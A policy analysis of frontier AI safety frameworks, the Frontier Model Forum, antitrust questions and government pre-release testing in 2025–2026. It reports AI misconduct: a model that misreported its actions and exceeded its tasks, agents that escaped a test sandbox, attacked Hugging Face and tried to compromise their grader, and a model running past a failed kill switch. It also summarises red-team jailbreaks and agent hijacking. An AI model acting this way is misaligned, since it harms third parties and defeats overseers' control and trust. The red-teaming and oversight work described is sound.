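The companies began to rewrite their frameworks soon after publishing them. OpenAI's April 2025 version replaced four risk levels with two, "High" and "Critical", each with a fuller definition. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk and left it to its usage rules. A new clause allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. In September 2025 Google, by contrast, widened the scope of its framework, adding a threshold for harmful manipulation and a fuller treatment of models that might resist being corrected or shut down.

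Anthropic made the most consequential change in February 2026, with the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the original policy, the company would pause training if it lacked the safeguards that a model's abilities required. The new version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and moves many of the strictest safeguards into the second group. *Time* reported that Anthropic would now consider delaying development only if its leaders believed both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

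Anthropic argued that if one careful company stopped development alone, less careful ones would set the pace, and the company could lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. It also said that a single company probably could not achieve some of the higher safeguards, such as protecting model weights against hostile states, without government help. In exchange, it promised a public roadmap of safety goals and a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases.

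The argument has force, since others may rely on a promise to stop that the company would not keep. But the original promise was valuable because it applied when rivals were close and stopping was expensive, which is when Anthropic has now made it conditional. The change is also hard to reconcile with the wording of the Seoul pledge, which makes no exception for what competitors do. Anthropic's best defence is the pledge's clause allowing companies to change their approach if they explain why, which Anthropic did at length.

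OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework again because its models are approaching or crossing thresholds that largely date from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework*. The company announced the rewrite in August 2026. That same month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical level for cyber ability. At about the same time, the company halted some training and put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold. There are good reasons to revise a threshold when a model gets near it, since testers then learn whether it was well drawn, but that is also when a company has most to gain from moving it.

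Laws have begun to affect these documents too. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices meet California's transparency law and the EU's code of practice. It uses the computing-power thresholds in those rules, while the older Preparedness Framework does not and may define catastrophic risk differently. OpenAI describes the older document as the foundation of its approach and says that it goes beyond the law in places. Readers now have to compare the two documents to know what OpenAI has promised.

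Companies now define their danger levels in more detail than they did in 2023 and commit to more regular reports. But they have also given themselves more ways to continue when a model reaches one of those levels, and these exceptions usually depend on what competitors are doing.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to the model it had launched earlier that month. It had planned to add the update to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. The law firm Fladgate, in its *AI Round-Up*, called the decision a rare case of a developer halting a release over safety. At first sight, OpenAI appears to have kept its Seoul promise.

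Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and did not always describe its actions accurately. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), Jain described a balance between persistence, which helps a model finish long tasks, and unauthorised behaviour, which persistence can also produce.

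The bar appears to have been internal. The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework set thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, but no comparable threshold for a model that misreports its work or exceeds its instructions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, attributes the decision to needing more time to meet "our safety standards". It describes safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough for its next use, and a review before each stage of development. An internal advisory group, which OpenAI set up in 2023, before the Seoul summit, may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

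OpenAI's published framework governed the release of the original GPT-6 Astra, which had reached the framework's highest level and was released with extra safeguards. Less than four weeks later, the company applied an unpublished standard to stop the update, citing failings that the framework's thresholds did not cover.

Outside pressure may have mattered as much as either. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that in the preceding months two OpenAI models escaped containment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and another accessed an Australian health database. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had just backed a call to slow development. Releasing a model known to exceed its instructions would have been hard to defend that week, whatever the framework required.

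An internal standard is useful because a company can apply it to a problem that nobody foresaw when the public document was written, but outsiders cannot use it. Jain said the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but the reports did not name the evaluations, and OpenAI's stated reasons included no pass mark. When the company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, readers had no fixed, published standard for comparing the two models.

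### The Hiroshima reporting framework

Governments have also tried to make companies' disclosures easier to compare. In October 2023 the G7 countries agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI as part of their Hiroshima process. It lists 11 actions, such as testing models before and after release, reporting on their limits and investing in security. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, launched a questionnaire for companies to describe how they apply the code.

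The questionnaire has seven parts, from how a company identifies risks to how it labels AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes the answers on a public website. The first set appeared in April 2025 and included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with many Japanese companies. Since every company answers the same questions, readers can easily compare how specific the answers are, which is difficult with frameworks that each company designs for itself. But the companies write their own answers and no auditor checks them. The questions concern a company's general practices, so no one could have learned from the answers in March 2025 what Google had found in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

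### The Paris Call of November 2026

The newest of these pledges is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which French President Emmanuel Macron announced on 9 November 2026. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) names the Seoul commitments and the Hiroshima process as part of its groundwork.

Accounts differ on who signed. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counts six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI, leaving nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. The declaration remained open to new signatures, which may explain the extra countries but not the missing company.

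The absentees matter more than the signatories. Neither the United States nor China signed, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. Google and Meta, which had both signed in Seoul, did not sign either. Only five of the nine companies on the Dutch list had made the Seoul commitments.

Developers promised to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets outsiders test some of its models could therefore keep the promise without changing anything. A more demanding passage commits the signatories to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent third-party evaluation. How much this requires depends on the standards, and it requires nothing in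 countries that have none.

Other parts go further than the Seoul text. Developers promised mechanisms to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. This had become a practical concern. Fladgate reports that on 20 September an automated kill switch failed and a model ran for more than two hours before engineers stopped it by hand. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository, which could include red-teaming protocols and stress test results. If they do, outsiders could compare models far more easily than they can from today's system cards.

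The wording on serious incidents is more tentative. The signatories "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about them and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Governments promised confidential channels for employees to raise concerns without retaliation.

None of these promises has a deadline, and the declaration sets no common limit on risk. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* said it was unclear how anyone would enforce them. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, made the same complaint in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*. Martin-Bariteau had no objection to the contents but argued they would never work without regulators to follow them up. The Seoul commitments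 had no regulators either, but they set a due date, so outsiders could tell that xAI was late.

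## The Frontier Model Forum and what rival firms may share

In the White House pledge of July 2023, companies agreed to work toward sharing information about risks and to join a forum for developing shared standards. Five days after making the pledge, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In *The AI Security Landscape*, the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole (2026), listed the same six members for a House subcommittee. Elon Musk's AI company and Mistral are not members, nor are any Chinese developers.

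### Who runs the Forum and what members owe it

The Frontier Model Forum falls under section 501(c)(6), the American tax category for trade associations and chambers of commerce, though it has a policy against lobbying. Its *Our mission* page lists three mandates: to identify best practices and support standards, to advance the science of AI safety and security, and to help industry, governments, academics and civil society share information. The Forum concentrates on large-scale dangers such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks.

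Member fees fund this work, and the sums are small. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives operating revenue of $2 million for fiscal year 2024 and $3 million for fiscal year 2025, or about $500,000 per member. It also lists six board members, one from each company, most of whom work in policy or public affairs.

The founders had also planned to bring in outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum's launch announcement, *Our purpose*, promised an advisory board of people from diverse backgrounds to guide strategy and priorities. An older version of *Our mission* still promised a global advisory board, but the current version mentions only the executive director and the members' board.

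To join, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. The Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a company can qualify without leading the field. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page also requires a company to:

- acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks
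- show that it has safety reviews that could delay or suspend a release
- show that it supports safety research, including evaluations by third parties
- take part in the Forum's activities and help pay for them for at least three years.

The criteria are mainly conditions for joining. A company has to prove that a safety review could stop a release, but no criterion requires it to stop one. The criteria also contain no procedure for complaints, penalties or expulsion. The board would presumably decide whether to discipline a member, but that member has a seat on the board, and expelling it would reduce the Forum's membership by a sixth. Members scored higher than other companies on the White House commitments, but the Forum has no visible way to make them keep their promises.

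### Shared methods and the AI Safety Fund

The Frontier Model Forum's most visible product is written guidance. By the end of July 2026, its *Publications* page listed 18 issue briefs and five technical reports on subjects from measuring training compute to securing AI agents. Any developer can use them, including those that don't qualify for membership.

A more recent project could make red-teaming results easier to compare. OpenAI used its own criteria to decide which of the jailbreaks that testers found in GPT-6 Astra were serious, and another company might have used different ones. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents a common scale for jailbreaks that get a model to help with cyberattacks. Assessors score how much ability the jailbreak adds, how broad that ability is, how easily an attacker could use the technique,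 and how easily someone could discover it. The Forum does not yet know whether different assessors reach similar ratings, and it is taking public comments until 21 December 2026.

The Forum also supports research through the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million programme begun in late 2023. The money came from the four founding companies and from philanthropists, including Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round of grants and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025.

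One grant went to SecureBio, the nonprofit that later tested Astra's biological knowledge. SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures whether a model can help solve practical problems in virus research. The test has 322 questions and includes original photographs and microscope images. Another recipient, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. It had not released them by the end of 2025 because reviewers first had to consider whether publication would help an attacker.

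Tests like these are useful to every developer, so no single company has much reason to pay for them alone. That makes them a good use of pooled money, but the fund's management has become less independent. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran the fund until announcing in June 2025 that it was closing down. The Forum, which answers to six companies that make frontier models, then took over, even though one of the fund's aims is to enable independent evaluations of such models.

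### How the information-sharing agreement works

The Forum's members signed their information-sharing agreement in March 2025. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the companies' experts and lawyers had spent the previous year working out its scope and legal protections. They had also made some trial runs, in which the Forum helped notify researchers at the other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models.

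A piece of information has to meet several conditions before it can pass from one company to another.

1. It must fall into one of three categories. *Vulnerabilities* are flaws in a model or its safeguards, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data. *Threats* concern attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, and include details of who is attacking and how. *Capabilities of concern* are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.
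2. It may go only to other members. Governments, academics and other developers receive nothing through this channel.
3. The recipient may use it only for listed purposes. The Frontier Model Forum names nine in its May 2026 brief on information sharing, including threat detection, safety evaluations, better safeguards and safety research.
4. The exchange must remain confidential. The Forum runs the legal and technical systems for this, which it also designed to protect intellectual property and to comply with antitrust law.

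Suppose one member's red team finds a series of prompts that makes its model explain how to disable a power grid's controls. The member can send the prompts to the other five as a vulnerability. They can try the prompts on their own models, generate similar examples, and train the models to refuse. They may not use the material to make a model better at attacking power grids, or for any other purpose unrelated to safety and security.

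The agreement sets terms for sharing, but the Forum calls it voluntary and describes no duty to share anything in particular, so a member could receive every warning and send none. Members also have more reason to share some categories of information than others. A jailbreak often works on several companies' models, and the company that finds it loses little by passing it on. But a company that tells rivals its unreleased model has acquired a dangerous ability also reveals how far its research has got. This third category is probably the most valuable for public safety, because it could give others early notice of what their own next models may do, but companies have the most reason to withhold it.

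### What the members say they have shared

Eleven months after the signing, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the exchange to develop guidance and test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, meaning questions on cyber or biological subjects that either a researcher or an attacker might ask.

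The update gives no numbers, such as how many items the members exchanged, how many companies contributed, or how quickly a warning reached the others. It also omits whether any warning prevented an attack. All its examples are about flaws and defences, so readers can't tell whether a company ever warned its rivals about a dangerous capability. In May the Forum added that sharing had "led to concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it didn't describe any of them.

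Some of this secrecy is necessary, since publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers. But publishing a yearly count of items in each category, with the typical time between discovery and notification, would not help them. Without such figures, outsiders could not tell whether the exchange is busy or nearly idle.

The Forum plans to expand its information-sharing, starting with other frontier developers, and is exploring how to share information with governments. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security, where companies could exchange warnings with each other and federal agencies. In February 2026 a senior cybersecurity official said there was no timeline for setting it up, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026). Meserole told Congress that strengthening existing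 channels would be faster than building new institutions. That is plausible, though this approach would also keep the Forum's own channel central.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

The May 2026 brief distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is an ongoing exchange in which participants warn one another about possible dangers. Incident reporting means formally notifying an authority of a specific event, usually because a law requires it. Incident response means containing the event and repairing the damage.

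The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models shows how incident response, incident reporting and information sharing differ. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes how about 1,200 AI agents escaped from the sealed environment in which OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Hundreds of them attacked the platform and tried to compromise the system that was grading them. Stopping the agents and pausing training were incident response. Notifying a regulator would be incident reporting. Telling the other Forum members how the agents escaped, so that they could check their own test environments, would be information sharing. The agreement gave Hugging Face, the victim, no claim to a warning because it is not a member of the Forum.

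The Forum recommends keeping the first two activities apart. It argues that companies would share less if joining an exchange could trigger a legal duty to report. It also considers voluntary channels better than mandatory reports for sharing near misses and early warning signs. Aviation has had a similar arrangement for decades. Pilots can report their mistakes in confidence because the reports help to prevent crashes. But American pilots send those reports to a programme run by NASA, not to an association of airlines. Under the Forum's arrangement, a company that classed a serious event as a near miss could discuss it with five competitors without informing the government or the public.

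### The campaign against model copying

Bloomberg's *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (April 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum's channel for a new purpose, sharing information to detect "adversarial distillation". OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Anthropic, Google and the Forum declined to comment.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the answers of a stronger one, the teacher. Developers do it legitimately to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. It becomes adversarial when an outsider does it covertly or against the developer's terms. The outsider sends the teacher many carefully chosen questions, often asking it to write out its reasoning, and uses the replies as training data. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, an outsider may also ask the teacher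 to correct a student's reasoning or to explain how it would grade an answer. Ordinary customers make the same requests for harmless reasons, which makes copying hard to detect. A copier who spreads the questions over several companies' models would be easier to spot if the companies shared what they observed.

The safety argument is that distillation copies a model's abilities without necessarily copying its safeguards. Meserole told Congress that hostile states could use the copies in cyberattacks, and that criminals could use any openly released copy. Both are real dangers. A company that spends months training its model to refuse requests for malware achieves less if a copy without those refusals is free to download.

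The commercial motive is equally clear. Bloomberg's source said US officials estimate that unauthorised distillation costs billions of dollars a year in lost profit. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* describes the campaign as a defence of the American companies' pricing power against cheaper Chinese models.

The scope of the campaign suggests that it is mainly commercial defence. A programme designed only for safety would concentrate on dangerous abilities such as virology and hacking, and would treat a reckless American copier as seriously as a Chinese one. In Bloomberg's account, the companies are looking for breaches of their terms of service, which forbid copying whether or not the copied ability is dangerous. The Forum's list of targets includes general reasoning and image interpretation as well as coding and science. The work may still make the public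 safer, but it also protects the members' revenue, and a cheaper competitor could reasonably ask whether safety or revenue determines what the members share.

Sharing information about distillation also raises legal questions. FDD, a national security research institute in Washington, warns that this information may include large amounts of customer data or details that companies use to set prices. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what companies may exchange under antitrust and export control law, especially about distillation.

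### Where antitrust law draws the line

Two members can safely tell each other that a certain prompt gets past their safeguards. Each then repairs its own model and decides alone when to release it. If they instead agreed to hold back their next models until spring, customers would wait longer for a better product, and neither company would risk losing those customers to the other. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If competitors agree only to limit output, courts usually condemn the agreement without weighing its benefits.

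Sharing technical warnings has some official support. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) stated that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information were unlikely to raise concerns under antitrust law, which both agencies enforce. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a law firm's analysis, notes that the statement covered indicators of attack and defensive measures, not prices, output, customers or strategic plans. The statement does not settle whether AI companies may coordinate the pace of development, their models' abilities or the timing of releases.

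Good intentions are a weak defence for that kind of coordination. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, holding that defendants cannot justify a restraint on competition by claiming that competition itself is unreasonable.

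Much of what a safety consortium might want to do falls between these two cases. A common danger threshold, for example, affects when each company can release a model. The commentator aicentral points out in *The “Safety” Cartel* that a company that helps set a threshold gains influence over whether a competitor's model can pass it. The Forum's third category raises a similar problem, because a warning about an unreleased model's abilities may also reveal its maker's plans. The standards body that the industry planned in autumn 2026 will face the same problem.

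Companies have little official guidance on these cases. The Justice Department and the FTC published guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 but withdrew them in December 2024. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* reported in July 2026 that the agencies were working on an update. A statute on joint research and production gives only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight.

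### The September 2026 lawsuit and the request for a waiver

The issue reached a court within days of the heads of four leading AI companies publicly endorsing a slowdown for the first time. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Fladgate summarises its three parts: evaluators with permanent access to the companies, coordination between leading developers on safety standards, and coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

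On 18 September four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the four companies that run these services in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of paying users. They argue that the leaders' statements amounted to an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of their subscriptions. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their argument that antitrust law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". That argument is close to the Supreme Court's reasoning in the engineers' case.

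The subscribers accept that any company may slow down on its own, and they do not object to companies asking the government for regulation or even an antitrust exemption. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that their complaint also cites a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. But that statement called on the government to support a global slowdown, which is the kind of request the subscribers say they accept.

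The hardest part of their case is proving that an agreement exists. Four executives publicly endorsed an idea on the same day. They may have had a deal, or each may have thought the idea was right and wanted to be seen supporting it. A joint schedule or an exchange of messages about release dates would be much stronger evidence.

Amodei had anticipated the legal problem and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". In a reply quoted in AP's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI face lawsuit over 'AI slowdown pact'* (2026), Altman welcomed consistent federal safety requirements but wrote that OpenAI could begin the work without "an anti-trust exemption or legislation". The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because companies can compare test methods and warn one another about flaws under existing law, as Altman implied, but a joint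 promise to slow down would be much riskier without legal protection.

Antitrust enforcers were unenthusiastic about an exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson was "deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both new regulation and an antitrust exemption, which he compared to "moat-digging". The concern is that large companies could write rules that smaller ones cannot afford to follow, while being immune from antitrust challenge. Mondaq reports that Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, considered existing law flexible enough for safety cooperation and offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, two prominent enforcers from the Biden administration, also saw no need for an exemption.

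The debate continued in November in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The Chamber asked contributors whether the law should treat an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities as ordinary safety cooperation or as conduct that needs special protection. One of the two positions it offered them was that no exemption is needed because existing antitrust principles are adequate. The contributors also considered whether companies need clearer guidance from the agencies.

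Guidance would help with the Forum's ordinary work, but it would not remove the danger shown by the September case. The agencies can say what they intend to prosecute, but they cannot stop subscribers from suing, and a private plaintiff may take a stricter view of safety cooperation than the government does. Only Congress could reliably protect a joint slowdown. A waiver would carry the danger Ferguson described, so it would need a narrow subject, a time limit and some public record of what the companies agreed. For now, companies that want to go slower have to do so separately or persuade a government to require it.

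### Three other consortia

Several other bodies bring AI companies together without asking them to reveal much about unreleased models, so their work is legally simpler than the Forum's.

MLCommons, an engineering consortium best known for measuring the speed of AI hardware, released a safety benchmark called AILuminate in December 2024. The benchmark uses thousands of prompts to measure how often a chatbot gives unsafe answers in 12 categories of harm, including violent crime and child exploitation. MLCommons keeps some of the prompts secret so that developers cannot train their models on them, and it grades each system on a five-point scale. In 2025 it added an early version of a benchmark for resistance to jailbreaks. A buyer can learn more about a product's everyday behaviour from the results than from the Forum's briefs, but a chatbot with a good grade could still help an expert attacker.

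The Coalition for Secure AI produces guidance for people who build and defend AI systems. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and others founded it in July 2024 under OASIS Open, a standards organisation. It works on problems such as checking where a model and its software components came from, and has since taken up the security of AI agents. Its publications are open to everyone, and companies decide whether to follow them.

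The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, set up the third and largest body in February 2024 to support the new US AI Safety Institute. More than 200 companies, universities and civil society groups joined at the start, including the Forum. Members contribute expertise to the government's guidelines and measurement methods. With so many participants, membership reveals little about any one company. The leading developers now also have individual testing agreements with CAISI, the institute's successor.

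## Testing agreements with the US and UK government institutes

The US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI in June 2025, signed its first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 August 2024. The 2023 White House commitments had called for outside red teaming but let each firm choose its testers. Under the new agreements, the two firms would also give the institute access to their models, and the institute could draw on government expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence and biology.

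### From two American agreements to five

NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes each agreement as a memorandum of understanding, which records what two parties intend and usually creates no enforceable duties. Each agreement provides a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" before and after their public release. The companies and the institute would also jointly research how to measure and reduce risks, and the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

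The agreements remained in place after the change of administration. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the centre's new name, CAISI, as a break with regulation "used under the guise of national security". But Tom's Hardware reports in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* that the centre continued largely the same work, testing models for cyber, biological and chemical risks.

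On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two older agreements to reflect Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), a spokesperson confirmed that both older partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda, but NIST did not say in its announcement which terms had changed. Tom's Hardware concluded that every major American frontier developer now took part, but that leaves out Meta and Amazon, which both belong to the Frontier Model Forum and signed the Seoul commitments.

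### What the agreements allow

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* outlines how the testing works. A developer gives CAISI access to a model before its public release, often in a version with safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from other parts of government may take part, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. CAISI can test the model again after release. The developer may use the findings to improve its product, but NIST describes such improvements as voluntary.

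The agreements also support testing in classified environments. Evaluators need secret information to score some questions about weapons, and they could not safely type it into a system that a private company can read. But the results of classified tests are the least likely to reach the public.

NIST's announcements leave out most of the terms that would show how strong the agreements are, including how long before release a company must hand over a model, which models count as major, how much time the evaluators get, and whether a company can stop CAISI from publishing a result.

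The announcements also don't mention a penalty for refusing access or a power to delay a release. Since OpenAI and Anthropic both describe the work as voluntary, a company can presumably withhold a model from the testers or release it against their advice. The US government's power to stop a release comes from other sources, such as export controls, which it used in June 2026 to temporarily restrict foreign access to two Anthropic models. An executive order that month called for a separate framework for early government access.

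### The joint tests of 2024

The first model that the American and British institutes tested together was an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reported the results in November 2024 in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and published results for OpenAI's o1 a month later.

NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes how the US and UK institutes tested the model. They had access for a limited period and gave OpenAI their findings before it released o1 on 5 December. They asked o1 questions, set it tasks to carry out with software tools in a virtual environment, and had scientists review the model's work. The National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency helped the American team with the cyber tests, and health and homeland security officials helped with the biology tests.

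To judge how much o1 added to what was already available, the institutes compared it with four earlier models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Test | o1 | Best earlier model |
|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cybersecurity challenges | 45% | 35% |
| UK: "apprentice" level challenges, from a set of 47 | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving machine-learning models (100% = best human improvement) | 48% | 49% |
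| UK: software engineering | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 57% | 58% |

The two institutes got opposite results on the cyber tests, with o1 ahead of earlier models in the American tests and behind in the British ones. In the American tests, o1 solved 18 challenges against an earlier model's 14, and it solved three cryptography problems that no other model had solved. The institutes used different challenges and warned that small differences might fall within the margin of error. Apart from the cryptography, the results are weak evidence that o1 was either better or worse at hacking than its predecessors.

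In biology, the American team found that o1 performed about as well as the best earlier models on multiple-choice research questions. It did better when it could use bioinformatics software, particularly on questions about DNA and protein sequences. UK AISI did not publish its biology findings.

The version of o1 that the institutes received made errors in using tools and formatting its answers. The institutes adapted their software to help it recover, but cautioned that a version better optimised for tools might score higher on many of the tests. The scores therefore apply only to the version they tested, and the product that OpenAI released may have been more capable. The institutes called their findings preliminary and acknowledged that more time and resources could have changed the conclusions.

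### Flaws that the testers found in 2025

The tests that OpenAI and Anthropic described in September 2025 were mainly attacks on safeguards and security, and they led to repairs. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers two projects. In one, CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. Early access helped CAISI's team learn how the system worked, and the team later attacked the released version.

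The team found two previously unknown security flaws. At first they seemed useless to an attacker because of other protections. The team then combined them with a method of hijacking the AI agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

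In the other project, which began in May 2025, UK AISI tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave it unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some protections removed, internal policy documents and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, single methods that defeat the safeguards across many requests. They met OpenAI's staff about once a week. After each round of attacks, OpenAI strengthened the system and the testers tried again.

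UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded by changing its software, correcting how it enforced its policies, and retraining some of its filters. UK AISI judged the full system to be substantially stronger as a result. By the end, developing a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, which would probably have got an ordinary user banned.

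Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that try to detect and block jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers got past them by hiding instructions and disguising harmful text, among other methods. Anthropic restructured its safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak, because a narrow repair would have left the system open to similar attacks. The testers also built software that automatically improved its attacks, and Anthropic was still using one result to strengthen its defences when it published the account.

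These accounts, which the companies wrote themselves, are the best public evidence that testing agreements make AI products safer, since they describe specific flaws and what the companies did about them. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) and the AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* are short notices that refer readers to the companies' posts, so outsiders learned mostly about the flaws that OpenAI and Anthropic chose to describe.

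The institutes and the companies also both want to fix any flaw a tester finds in a safeguard. But a company has much less reason to welcome evidence that its new model is too dangerous to release. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentioned delaying a release because of what the institutes found.

### Results from 2026

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, an average of about two a month since the first agreements. Some were of advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST did not say how many evaluations have public results, but at least two do, the joint tests of 2024. CAISI later stopped publishing its reports, and in August members of Congress began asking why, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report in La Nación.

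UK AISI kept publishing, and in May it tested a new version of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had advanced hacking abilities and had not been released to the general public. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the model completed both of the institute's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. It succeeded in six of ten attempts on one range and three of ten on the other, and no model had completed the second range before.

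Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Even 7% would be worrying, because an attacker can run a model repeatedly, and ten independent attempts would give about an even chance of at least one success.

The institute also estimated that models' performance on cyber tasks had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its November 2025 estimate of eight months. The new rate implies nearly a sixfold increase each year, compared with less than threefold under the old one. UK AISI did not know whether the faster pace would last. Its main comparison limited each model to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), so the results probably understate what the models could do with a higher limit. Some of its experiments allowed up to 100 million tokens.

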